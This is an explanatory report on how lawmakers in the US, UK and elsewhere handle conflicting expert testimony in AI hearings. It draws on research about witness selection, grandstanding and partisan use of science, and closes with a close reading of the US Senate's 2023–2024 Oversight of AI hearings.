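# How lawmakers weigh competing expert claims in legislative hearings on AI

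## What a legislative hearing is and how to tell whether testimony mattered

A legislative hearing is a session in which a committee of lawmakers takes statements from invited witnesses and questions them on the record. Committees hold hearings to learn about a subject before writing a law, to check on agencies and companies, and to draw public attention to an issue. In the 2020s, legislatures in several countries have held hearings on artificial intelligence (AI). The witnesses have included company executives, academics, campaigners, people who test AI models for dangerous abilities, and people who say an AI product harmed them. They often contradict one another, both about facts and about things nobody yet knows. Few lawmakers could settle these disputes themselves, but some of what they hear ends up in statutes.

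How much a witness can change depends a good deal on procedure: who invited them, how long the questioning lasts, and whether the committee has a bill to consider after the testimony.

### Who chooses the witnesses and what the committee can do afterwards

Witnesses testify before a committee of the US Congress only by invitation. Staff look for candidates and often interview them beforehand, and the chair usually sends the invitation letter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of short guides, committees generally try to include a range of views but may invite only witnesses who share one view. The committee also sets the order of witnesses, and can place one after another so that the later one can respond to the earlier. It can also invite a celebrity to attract media coverage.

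In both chambers, a majority of the minority party's members on a committee can demand a day of hearings with their own witnesses. They rarely do, because the majority normally agrees to some of their witnesses in advance. *House Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the rule as a "backstop". Some House committees gave the minority a third of the witness slots and others gave it one per panel, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011). A hearing with three witnesses for a proposal and one against is therefore some evidence of who chairs the committee, but very little evidence of how expert opinion divides.

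House rules give each member only five minutes to question each witness, though a committee can grant chosen members up to an hour, split equally between the parties. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees set their own, and some of those are also five minutes. Staff often draft the questions, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and senators can send more in writing afterwards. House witnesses from outside government must disclose related federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and any directorship or similar post in an organisation with a stake in the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) does not list research money from private companies among these disclosures, though that is what one might most want an academic testifying about AI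 to disclose.

After a hearing, a congressional committee can hold a markup, a session in which members amend a bill and vote on it, and then send the bill to the full chamber. But no rule requires the committee to mark up a bill or to base legislation on what it heard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026).

In the UK House of Commons, by contrast, a select committee is a cross-party group of members of Parliament (MPs) that examines a subject or a government department, usually through an inquiry, a longer investigation that ends in a report. The committee picks a topic and asks the public for written statements, called written evidence, which it usually publishes. It then chooses people to question in person. Staff prepare a briefing with suggested questions, and each committee decides how to divide them among its members. According to the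 House of Commons guidance *Witnesses and oral evidence*, MPs should use questions to draw out evidence and leave their own views for the report. The guidance describes how members should behave and does not prove that they do.

The chair then presents a draft report, which members discuss and amend in private. They agree the great majority of reports without a vote, and the House of Commons' *Considering and amending reports* presents this as a strength of the system. But it also makes the process harder to study. If two witnesses disagreed and the committee sided with one of them, the finished paragraph may be the only evidence of the argument over which to believe. The published minutes record votes and rejected alternative drafts, but both are uncommon.

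A select committee's report is not binding. By convention, the government replies within two months. When an MP complained in June 2026 that a department had ignored a report, the Chair answered that there was no power to compel a response (Hansard, *Point of Order*).

In the UK, a separate body called a public bill committee examines a particular bill. It usually has 17 MPs, in proportion to the parties' strength in the House, and disbands when it has finished. For a bill with a set timetable, seven of its members propose the witnesses. The House of Commons' *Programming sub-committee* lists the minister, the opposing spokesperson and the whips (the parties' managers) among the usual seven, so the people with most at stake in the bill choose whom to propose, although the full committee can amend their choices. Witnesses get fixed slots. The UK Parliament's *Deregulation Bill evidence programme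 announced* (2014) gave the Trades Union Congress and the union Unite half an hour between them on 25 February 2014. The committee began considering the bill itself two days later.

A witness before a bill committee speaks to the members who are about to go through the text line by line, but may have a better chance of changing a minister's mind than of changing the bill. On a government bill, the minister is not free to accept a good point on the spot, because the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) tells departments to keep amendments to a minimum and to get a Cabinet committee's agreement for any they make after introduction. If a bill has already been through the House of Lords, the committee takes no oral evidence.

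The choice of witnesses can itself be disputed. In January 2025, a committee on a bill unrelated to AI backed the sponsor's late decision to discuss her witness list in private. The next morning, after a public outcry, the sponsor said the committee would hear from psychiatrists after all. This account comes from da Costa (2025), a former legislative adviser to two Conservative prime ministers and a critic of how the committee was running. Da Costa added that disability groups were still missing from the list.

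### Why committees hold hearings, and why the transcript won't tell you

Congressional researchers sort hearings into four types. Legislative hearings gather information for a possible bill, oversight hearings review how agencies carry out the law, investigative hearings look into suspected wrongdoing, and Senate confirmation hearings examine a president's nominees. The labels overlap in practice and describe a hearing's formal business, which can differ from its chair's goals.

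A committee chair may hold a hearing to learn, to build a public record for a position they already hold, to make a company answer for its conduct, or to get news coverage, and may have several of these motives at once. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senate staff deciding whether to schedule a hearing define the information they need and also "determine the points they wish to communicate". They can do the latter before any witness testifies.

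The choice of witnesses gives a partial clue to a hearing's purpose. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, found that congressional committees invite relatively more witnesses from universities, think tanks and government when they are not considering a bill, and relatively more from unions and trade and membership associations when they are. They interpret the first pattern as learning and the second as gauging support and building a case. That is a sensible reading of an average over decades of hearings, but we can't infer from it what the chair of any single hearing intended.

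A hearing transcript often doesn't show why a lawmaker asked a question. Some questions are plainly accusations, such as the example in *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?" But suppose a senator asks a researcher how a licensing agency, whose permission developers would need before releasing certain AI models, could tell which models are dangerous. The senator may not know, may have a bill that creates such an agency and want a respectable answer in the record, or may oppose the bill and expect the researcher to flounder. The wording would be the same in each case. Rudra and colleagues trained software to guess a questioner's party from the question alone. It was right 59% of the time, only modestly better than always guessing the more common party, and a questioner's purpose is surely harder to infer than their party.

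An answer in the transcript doesn't show that anyone learned it at the hearing. The committee usually has the witness's written statement a day or more ahead, and staff may have talked to the witness before that, so a senator who looks surprised may have heard the point already. Presumably, a member who says nothing at the hearing may also rewrite a clause later because of the testimony.

### The test for influence

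Since motives are mostly out of reach, it makes more sense to look at texts, which have dates. Claim tracing means following one assertion from testimony through reports and drafts to the wording of a bill. Testimony counts as having influenced a text when all of the following hold:

1. The claim was absent from earlier drafts.
2. It appears after the testimony, in similar terms.
3. Lobbying, letters or staff work do not explain it better.

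The standard for "similar terms" has to be fairly strict. If a witness says that AI is risky and a bill later includes the same claim, the match doesn't show that the testimony had any influence, because hundreds of people were saying so. A shared unusual number, unusual definition or particular remedy is much better evidence. Changes in certainty also matter. Witnesses use hedges, words such as "may" or "not yet" that limit how sure a claim is, and a report that drops the hedge makes a different claim from the witness's.

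In an invented example, a bill would make AI developers report serious failures to a regulator within 30 days of confirming them. At a hearing, a hospital engineer explains that her team took eleven weeks to confirm a fault in a system that ranked emergency patients, and that the 30 days should start when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect a failure. Both earlier drafts started the period at confirmation, but an amended bill a month later starts it at "reasonable grounds to suspect". In the published letters, every company asks for a longer deadline and none mentions the starting point. A staff memo from before the hearing doesn't mention it either, so the engineer's testimony passes the test.

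At the same hearing, a law professor argues that a fixed fine does not deter a large company and that fines should rise with turnover. Earlier drafts of the bill had a fixed fine, and the amended bill sets it at 2% of worldwide turnover. Six weeks before the hearing, however, a consumer group had sent the bill's sponsor a letter proposing 2%, with the same definition of turnover that is now in the bill. The professor had mentioned neither the rate nor the definition. The letter therefore explains the change better, and the professor's testimony fails the test, although from the drafts and transcript alone it would have seemed to matter as much as the engineer's. The professor may still have given the sponsor the confidence to include the clause, but the test does not count that influence.

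The test can go wrong in both directions. Private meetings often leave no record, and US lobbying disclosures list the client and the bill but not the wording the lobbyist asked for, so a pass means only that testimony is the best available explanation. Missing real influence is probably the larger problem. Governments change bills in advance to avoid trouble they expect in Parliament. Meg Russell, a professor who studies Parliament, told a committee in evidence published by the UK Parliament that this effect is "probably the most important and the least measurable". If a minister drops a clause because a formidable witness is due next week, that witness has influenced the bill, but no comparison of published drafts will show it. Testimony that persuades a committee to leave a bill alone is nearly as hard to detect. When a hearing comes before any draft exists, as often happens in Congress,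 one can check only whether the idea had already appeared in older bills or members' speeches.

### Four outcomes

People say that testimony "shaped the debate" or "informed the legislation", phrases that cover almost anything. It helps to keep four outcomes apart.

- **A member repeats the claim**, in a question, a speech or a press release. This is cheap, and the member may have invited the witness in order to have something to repeat.
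- **A committee adopts it in a report.** A sentence saying that a witness "told us" something is a summary. Adoption means that the committee states the claim as its own finding or builds a recommendation on it.
- **It goes into a bill**, either at introduction or by amendment. Most bills stop here or earlier; House committees act on only a minority of those they receive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*.
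- **It becomes law**, perhaps in a narrower form than the witness wanted.

A claim made in a hearing can go straight into a bill without first appearing in a report. It can also end up in a widely praised report that no government acts on. Even when a claim reaches a bill, the hearing may not be the reason. In the invented case, the engineer's and the professor's points both got into the bill, but only the engineer's got there through the hearing.

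### Which hearings, and what they cannot show

The nine sets of hearings that follow come from the US Congress, California's legislature, the UK Parliament, and the Senates of Brazil and Australia. This report includes them because they have both a public record of what witnesses said and an outcome that an outsider can trace, which is unusual for hearings.

A hearing that produced no report, bill or quarrel was unlikely to get onto a list like this, so nobody can tell from these nine cases how often testimony changes a law, and any rate calculated from them would probably be too high. Comparisons between countries are hardly more reliable. Brazil and Australia have one case each, and if their senators treated experts differently, the reason could be the rules, the year, the party in power or the particular bill. Well-documented hearings also tend to be the famous ones, which attract the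 most lobbying, so there will be more rival explanations for a change in the text than there would be for an obscure bill about, say, procurement. The latest hearings took place in autumn 2026, and laws usually take longer to pass than the time since then, so the lack of one so far is no evidence that the witnesses failed to persuade.

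## Whom the US Congress invites and how its members question experts

Political scientists have assembled records of tens of thousands of US congressional hearings since 1960. These records show what an ordinary hearing looks like, which nine well-documented cases cannot, so researchers can use them to check whether the witness list at an AI hearing was unusual. The records also give some idea of what happens to researchers when they testify.

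### Who testifies

Ban and colleagues collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the affiliations into 18 types by matching them, with software and by hand, against about a million names from lobbying disclosures, donor records, lists of federal agencies and similar sources. They classified witnesses by affiliation because a committee can see it when deciding whom to invite, whereas a witness's ideology is hard to establish.

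| Type of witness | Share of witnesses, 1960–2018 |
|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Private citizens | 2.8% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |
| Eight smaller types together | 8.9% |

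Researchers' share of witnesses has grown over the decades, but the total number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak. Coding witnesses by affiliation has a weakness for AI hearings, because a computer scientist who leaves a university for an AI company moves from "research" to "corporation" even though the testimony might be the same.

Ban and colleagues also estimated how much analytical information each type of witness supplied, meaning testimony about causes, effects and evidence rather than statements of position or experience. They counted keywords in transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016, using a standard dictionary's list of words about thinking and words that members often use when they ask for information. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these keywords, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest.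 In an average testimony of 1,923 words, federal officials used about 32 more keywords than private citizens.

This measures vocabulary, so a confident but mistaken forecast of job losses from AI would score as well as a careful one. A parent describing what a chatbot wrote to their child would probably score low, even if nobody else at the hearing had better evidence.

Once a committee has a bill, its witnesses shift from researchers and officials to unions and associations. Ban and colleagues controlled for the committee, the policy area and the two-year Congress, so the shift doesn't simply come from some committees handling more bills. They think a chair without a bill is freer to hear experts because the chair has no position to defend yet.

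Corporations fit this account less well, because they too made up a larger share of witnesses when there was no bill. A company may know its technology better than any outsider, but it also has an interest in how Congress first understands the problem. If AI hearings follow the average pattern, unions and trade associations will tend to testify after companies and academics have described what there is to regulate.

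The other strong influence is whether the president's party controls the House. When it did not, the share of federal officials among witnesses at House legislative hearings fell by 2.6 percentage points, or about one witness in forty. The share of researchers rose by two points, which is more than a fifth of their usual share. Ban and colleagues think that committees distrust officials who answer to the other party's president and look elsewhere for expertise. The drop occurred only on subjects that the president often discussed in State of the Union speeches, so it would probably occur in AI hearings only when the president makes AI a priority. Which party held the majority made no difference to the share of researchers. Staff resources may have mattered more, since the committees that had relied most on Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called fewer researchers after it was abolished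 in 1995.

### Whether a new subject brings in academics

AI was a fairly new subject for most committees in the early 2020s, and there is some reason to think that committees are more likely to invite professors when a subject is new. In the working paper *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye counted the witnesses at hearings from 1969 to 2021 who were researchers at universities with the highest level of research activity. To measure how new a subject was, Dye compared a short summary of each hearing with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. A hearing counted as newer if its summary contained words that no earlier one had used, if its words had been rare before, or if its overall meaning, as estimated by a language model, was further from that of recent hearings.

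On all three measures, academics made up a larger share of the witnesses at newer hearings, while think tanks and federal agencies made up a smaller share, so committees were not just calling more experts of every kind. Dye explains this by how each organisation rewards its staff. Universities reward original publications whether or not politicians care about the subject, so some academic has often studied a problem before it becomes political. A think tank that has to show its donors results has less reason to study the problem until Congress seems likely to return to it. Once think tanks have studied it, committee staff find their reports easier to use than journal articles, and academics' share of the witnesses falls.

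The effect is probably small at most hearings. Dye reports that academics' share of the panel rises by about six percentage points between a fairly familiar subject and a fairly unfamiliar one (one standard deviation below and above the average). But this appears to be a prediction for the House Science Committee, where academics are common. Academics appeared at only 21% of all hearings and made up 18% of the panel when they did, or about 4% of witnesses overall. From that base, the same coefficient gives a rise of a little over one point.

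Dye didn't compare academics with companies, the comparison that matters most for AI. A company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has to understand those models to sell them, so it already has expertise to offer before any committee asks. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, describes the participants in the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023–2024 as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry. Dye's finding may well hold for AI when a committee is choosing between a professor and a think tank, but it is a poor guide to how a committee chooses between a professor and a chief executive.

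### How members question researchers

A researcher who is invited may face few questions about the research, because members may grandstand, which means using question time to make a political statement instead of to obtain information. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park scored members' statements for grandstanding by their wording. Political messages score high, while procedural remarks and requests for information score low.

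*Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, examined how members treated witnesses from universities and think tanks in transcripts from 1997 to 2018. It measured grandstanding and analytical engagement, meaning how far members engaged with a witness's analysis. Members of both parties grandstanded more when questioning researchers, especially those from think tanks, and especially on polarised issues. Republicans grandstanded more and showed less analytical engagement than Democrats, most clearly with university scholars. Members whose constituents had less formal education also grandstanded more towards researchers.

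The paper's abstract reports no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether a professor testifying would notice the difference between the parties. The transcripts also end in 2018, when few members had a public position on AI. The finding about polarised issues seems most likely to apply to AI hearings, but it implies that members' treatment of AI researchers will depend on how partisan AI becomes, which could change within a few years.

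Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. An AI researcher can therefore expect more grandstanding at a hearing on the dangers of chatbots than at one on the wording of an audit requirement, even from the same senators.

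Until recently, researchers who wanted to study large numbers of such exchanges had to start with plain-text transcripts in inconsistent formats. Rudra and colleagues split the transcripts of 16,130 hearings from 2003 onwards into about 3.3 million utterances, labelled them as questions or answers, and matched questions with answers. Their software labelled 87% of a hand-checked sample correctly. Researchers can use the resulting dataset, C-QUERI, to measure things such as how the form of a question affects the answer. They could also check how often a member restates a witness's "may" as "will" in the next question, which nobody seems to have done at scale.

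Rudra and colleagues' software was only modestly good at guessing a questioner's party overall, but its performance varied widely among the committees that have since held AI hearings. In House Energy and Commerce, it was right 64% of the time, about ten points better than always guessing the more common party. The gain over that baseline was about seven points in the two chambers' Judiciary committees and almost nothing in the Senate Commerce Committee. The gain does not measure hostility. It was also small in the House Oversight Committee, which is notorious for party fights, perhaps because both parties there attack witnesses in much the same language.

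C-QUERI can't yet show whether AI hearings are different. It contains only transcripts available by April 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before any of the US hearings discussed below. Official transcripts can take up to two years to appear.

### Whether the two parties use the same research

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, by Furnas, LaPira and Wang (*Science*, April 2025), traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents, and in 191,118 publications by think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents cited an average of 196 more papers in the following Congress.

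The parties also cited largely different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the papers had citations from both parties, partly because a paper with a single citation can't have been cited by both. To account for this, Furnas and colleagues shuffled the party labels at random, keeping the number of citations for each paper and each party fixed, and found that chance would produce an overlap of 12 to 13%. Among papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, the overlap was 31%, compared with an expected 59%.

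Different agendas explain some of this, but the gap remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, both documents were think tank reports on the minimum wage. The left-leaning think tank cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning one cited research almost entirely on how it affects employment. Only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both documents. Both bodies of research are relevant to the decision, so a lawmaker who read only one of the documents would have missed relevant evidence, even without reading anything false.

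Furnas and colleagues considered whether Republicans cite less science because they spend more of their hearings grandstanding. They think this is unlikely because the gap was about the same on highly politicised issues as on others, though they want more evidence. Republicans could still grandstand more towards researchers, since many of the citations presumably come from witnesses' prepared statements, which are part of the hearing documents and were written before any member asked a question. A citation in a hearing record therefore doesn't show that a member read the paper or relied on it.

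Trust may be part of the explanation. In a survey of roughly 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists, 96% of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Among Democrats, 44% trusted them completely, compared with 10% of Republicans. Furnas and colleagues caution that citing less science does not mean using less evidence overall. They add that American scientists are mostly Democrats and may study the questions that Democrats ask.

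In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) compared the overlap in each scientific field with what chance would produce. Economics had about half the expected overlap, while computer science had only 20 to 25%, similar to the humanities. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas suggests that the more political a topic is, the more partisan the science cited on it. That doesn't obviously fit computer science, which was hardly a partisan issue in the period they studied. The findings are weak evidence about how the parties use AI research today, because the congressional documents end with the Congress of 2019–2020 and computer science covers far more than AI. They still give some reason not to assume that the parties will share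 sources on a technical subject.

### The same uncertainty on both sides

Members of the two parties can draw opposite conclusions from the same scientist's testimony. Meyer (2006), in *Intractable Debate*, compared congressional hearings on climate science from 1991, 1995 and 2005. Climate research advanced a great deal over those years, but the arguments at the hearings hardly changed.

In 1991 a House subcommittee heard three climate scientists. Jerry Mahlman, who ran a federal climate laboratory, gave probabilities for a series of predicted changes and expressed little doubt about them. Richard Lindzen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought better models would show that warming was not much of a problem. Ralph Cicerone of the University of California, Irvine, stressed the danger of knowing so little about such a complex system. They disagreed about how serious climate change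 was, but all three wanted more research and agreed that climate models were not yet useful for deciding policy but would be within about ten years. Most of the politicians present were content to wait. The exception was Representative George Brown, who objected in a written statement that scientific uncertainty had become an "operational synonym for inaction".

By 1995 Republicans suspected scientists of exaggerating the threat of climate change, and Congress was considering large cuts to climate research. Patrick Michaels, a climate researcher sceptical of the mainstream view, told a House subcommittee that the models were flawed and that scientists like him had been shut out. Robert Watson, speaking for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, said that workable policies existed but that governments would have to choose among them under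 considerable uncertainty. In effect, Michaels treated uncertainty as a reason to hold back, while Watson thought governments could act despite it. In 2005, well after the promised ten years, senators and witnesses argued about what counts as good science. One side wanted results that others could verify and replicate, which would rule out climate models more or less permanently, and the other wanted peer review.

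Meyer studied three hearings, which he says he chose "somewhat haphazardly", and they can't establish his conclusion that such hearings impede policy. Congress might have done just as little about the climate without them, and Meyer didn't trace any testimony to a decision. His evidence better supports the narrower point that uncertainty doesn't determine what a lawmaker should do. Members can treat it as a reason to wait if they fear the cost of regulation, or as a reason for precaution if they fear the harm, without misquoting the scientist. Mahlman made a similar point in 1991, when he told members that "every decision you make has equivalent or greater uncertainties".

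This should also apply to AI, because it isn't specific to climate. A witness who says that nobody knows whether the next generation of models will be dangerous gives an argument both to the senator who wants licensing and to the senator who wants to leave companies alone. In his 1995 testimony, Mahlman put probabilities on future climate events and on future progress in climate research in a single list, although these are different kinds of forecast. An AI researcher could easily make the same mistake with the chance that a model will cause serious harm and the chance that tests will be able to detect the danger in time.

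The advice to wait for more research may apply less well to AI. The climate scientists of 1991 asked for a public research programme whose results anyone could read. Much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to AI companies, so a committee can ask them for it or write a law requiring them to disclose it. Ten years is also a much longer wait in AI, since companies release new models every few months.

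## The US Senate's Oversight of AI hearings, 2023–2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. ChatGPT had been released less than six months before the first hearing. The subcommittee had no AI bill before it, and Blumenthal said he wanted to use the series to "write the rules of AI".

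| Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| May 2023, rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) |
| July 2023, principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| September 2023, legislating | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
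| January 2024, journalism | Danielle Coffey (News/Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| April 2024, election deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire's secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (DeepMedia) |
| September 2024, insiders | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (University of California, Berkeley) |

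The mix of witnesses was unusual for Congress. Eight of the 21, or 38%, worked for technology companies, and a third came from universities. Both shares are about four times what corporations and researchers usually have. No federal officials testified, though they are normally the largest group. No witness represented a union or testified as a private citizen harmed by an AI product. Ban and colleagues found that committees hear more from companies and researchers when they are not considering a bill. These hearings roughly fit that pattern, but they are an extreme case.

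### Licences or rules for particular uses

At the May hearing, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government license the development and release of models above a capability threshold. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits, according to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold would be. Altman thought the amount of computing power behind a model would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to define the threshold by dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

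Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to adopt what she called "precision regulation", which would regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, and companies would have to assess the effects of those uses and test for bias.

Senator Mazie Hirono saw a difficulty with regulating AI by use, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. A general-purpose model has no single use when its developer releases it. Rules about uses mostly bind the business that later applies the model, while a licence binds the developer beforehand. A licence for the underlying model won't do much if the main worry is a bank that relies on a biased system to grant credit, but rules about permitted uses come too late if the worry is a criminal who wants a pathogen.

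Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of current AI, wanted a safety review before any company released a system to about 100 million people, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted an agency to monitor systems after release, with the power to recall them. But he warned that licensing could go wrong if only big companies could afford it and nothing else really changed. Altman agreed that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. OpenAI and IBM could each have complied easily with their own proposals, since OpenAI could afford a licence and IBM already offered tools for checking business uses of AI for bias. This is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but it doesn't show that either was wrong.

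Montgomery's position also depended somewhat on who was asking. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Congress should create an agency, she said, "I don't think so." Later, Senator Cory Booker described the agencies that regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine needing something like that for AI, and she said "absolutely". He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency. She replied that Congress needed the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand new risks, ending with "So, yes." Anyone who quoted only her exchange with Booker could report that all three witnesses wanted a new agency. Senator Peter Welch, who spoke next, still counted two of the three in favor, which seems right.

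Hawley preferred to let people sue because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, and that it was unclear which existing laws would cover mass-produced misinformation. Blumenthal thought a new agency would need money and scientific staff, or the companies would "run circles around" it.

By July the disagreement had narrowed, partly because of whom the subcommittee invited. All three witnesses feared catastrophic harm from AI and supported new federal rules, but they differed over what would make a system safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of that hearing, records that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for compulsory tests while admitting that the science of testing was "in its infancy". He didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing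 one ran them. Russell, a computer scientist, favoured methods that give mathematical guarantees. Until those existed, he wanted the government to force companies to recall any system that broke certain rules, which he thought would make them spend money on understanding their own models. Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wanted licences, as well as non-profit laboratories in several countries to research defences against AI that escapes control.

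The September panel of Dally, Hartzog and Smith (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*) was more divided. Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licences for advanced models in high-risk settings. Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction and thought regulation should depend on the application. Hartzog, a law professor, considered transparency and ethics principles half measures and wanted Congress to ban some uses.

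### Present harms, future dangers and a pause

In May, Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman's answer was about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", but he didn't say how. Ten weeks later, Bengio told the same subcommittee that Altman had said it could go "terribly wrong". The change was small, but it shows that a scientist, as well as senators, strengthened someone else's claim.

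Marcus talked mostly about harms that had already happened or seemed close, including a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. He thought long-term risk deserved attention but said "I don't think that's where we are right now". Montgomery worried that an argument over a new agency would distract from holding companies responsible for what they were already doing. Altman was content that the hearing had mostly covered current risks, but he also wanted time to discuss the dangers of more capable systems.

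In July, Amodei responded by dividing the risks by when he expected them. He said bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already here, misuse of AI for things like biological weapons would come next, and truly autonomous systems might threaten humanity later. He saw testing as a common structure to which regulators could add new concerns one at a time. This removes some of the conflict, because a regulator can test a model for both bias and knowledge of pathogens, but Congress still has to decide which tests to fund first.

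The witnesses and senators gave less time to whether to slow AI development. In March 2023 an open letter had called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Hawley asked the May witnesses about it. Altman replied that tests mattered more than a fixed period, since nobody had said what would happen after six months. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Marcus had signed the letter, but told Hawley he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and that his real concern was the release of unreviewed systems to enormous numbers of people.

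Blumenthal then said that the rest of the world would not wait. Booker said "Nobody's pausing", and Marcus, the only signatory on the panel, agreed with him rather than defend the letter's main demand. Bengio and Russell had also signed the letter. When Blumenthal raised the subject with them in July, he said he didn't think a pause would happen and, without asking either of them to make the case for one, moved on to which countries were America's closest competitors.

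### Leach's analysis of the six hearings

Leach studied the recordings and transcripts of all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, to see which ideas about AI the participants shared. The method was thematic analysis, in which a researcher marks passages of text and groups them by what they have in common. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and wrote memos about the assumptions in them. Three ideas kept recurring:

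- AI will bring enormous benefits, in medicine and climate policy for example.
- Its development is inevitable, so attempts to restrain it are futile.
- American companies must stay ahead of foreign rivals, and American rules should reflect American values.

Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators adopted them, which made present harms seem like an acceptable tradeoff and strong limits seem impossible or unpatriotic. Leach also finds that senators often dropped the uncertainty in the industry's testimony and spoke as if its claims were already proven.

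In the main example, Altman told the May hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with problems "like climate change and curing cancer", but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the July hearing, as Leach quotes him, Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses" of AI and listed curing cancer and new technology to help stop climate change, without repeating Altman's caveat about current systems.

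But Blumenthal had already spoken of the "promises" of curing cancer and modelling the climate in his opening statement in May, before Altman spoke. He might have got these ideas from Altman's written statement or from a private meeting with Altman that he mentioned, but they were also common in articles about AI that spring. Because the claim preceded the testimony, the example fails the test for influence set out earlier. It also isn't a very clean case of a lost hedge, because Blumenthal spoke of AI's "potential" to cure diseases when he opened the July hearing and dropped the hedge later that afternoon.

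Leach's second example is weaker. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said in May that AI's "positive potential" was enormous and that drug companies "could" use it to find new treatments. Durbin kept the hedges "potential" and "could", and he too spoke before any witness did.

Senators' statements about danger provide better evidence of dropped hedges. Amodei testified that extrapolating from current systems suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would, in two to three years, be able to supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, said in his opening remarks that "a number of you" had put the timeline at two years before the most severe biological dangers appeared, and that it might be shorter. He had used the lower end of the range, presented a risk as an expected event and attributed the estimate to more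 witnesses. Later that afternoon he said that all the witnesses agreed superhuman AI was not decades away but "perhaps just a couple of years". Bengio corrected him, saying that there was a lot of uncertainty and that it could take a few years or a couple of decades.

Leach's explanation, that senators absorb the industry's optimism, doesn't account for this. A simpler explanation is that politicians strengthen claims that support acting now, and Blumenthal wanted Congress to act.

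### How far to trust the study

Leach gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, where industry representatives are "ten of sixteen". The correct number is 21, because the official lists for the first three hearings have nine names and Leach's appendix has twelve for the others. The figure of 16 is probably a mistake, since no combination of whole hearings adds up to it, but it affects the claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. The industry count is ten only if it includes Marcus and Bengio, and ten of 21 is slightly under half. Adding Mitchell and the two former OpenAI insiders, Toner and Saunders, brings the count to 13, or 62%, but Toner and Saunders testified largely as critics of the industry.

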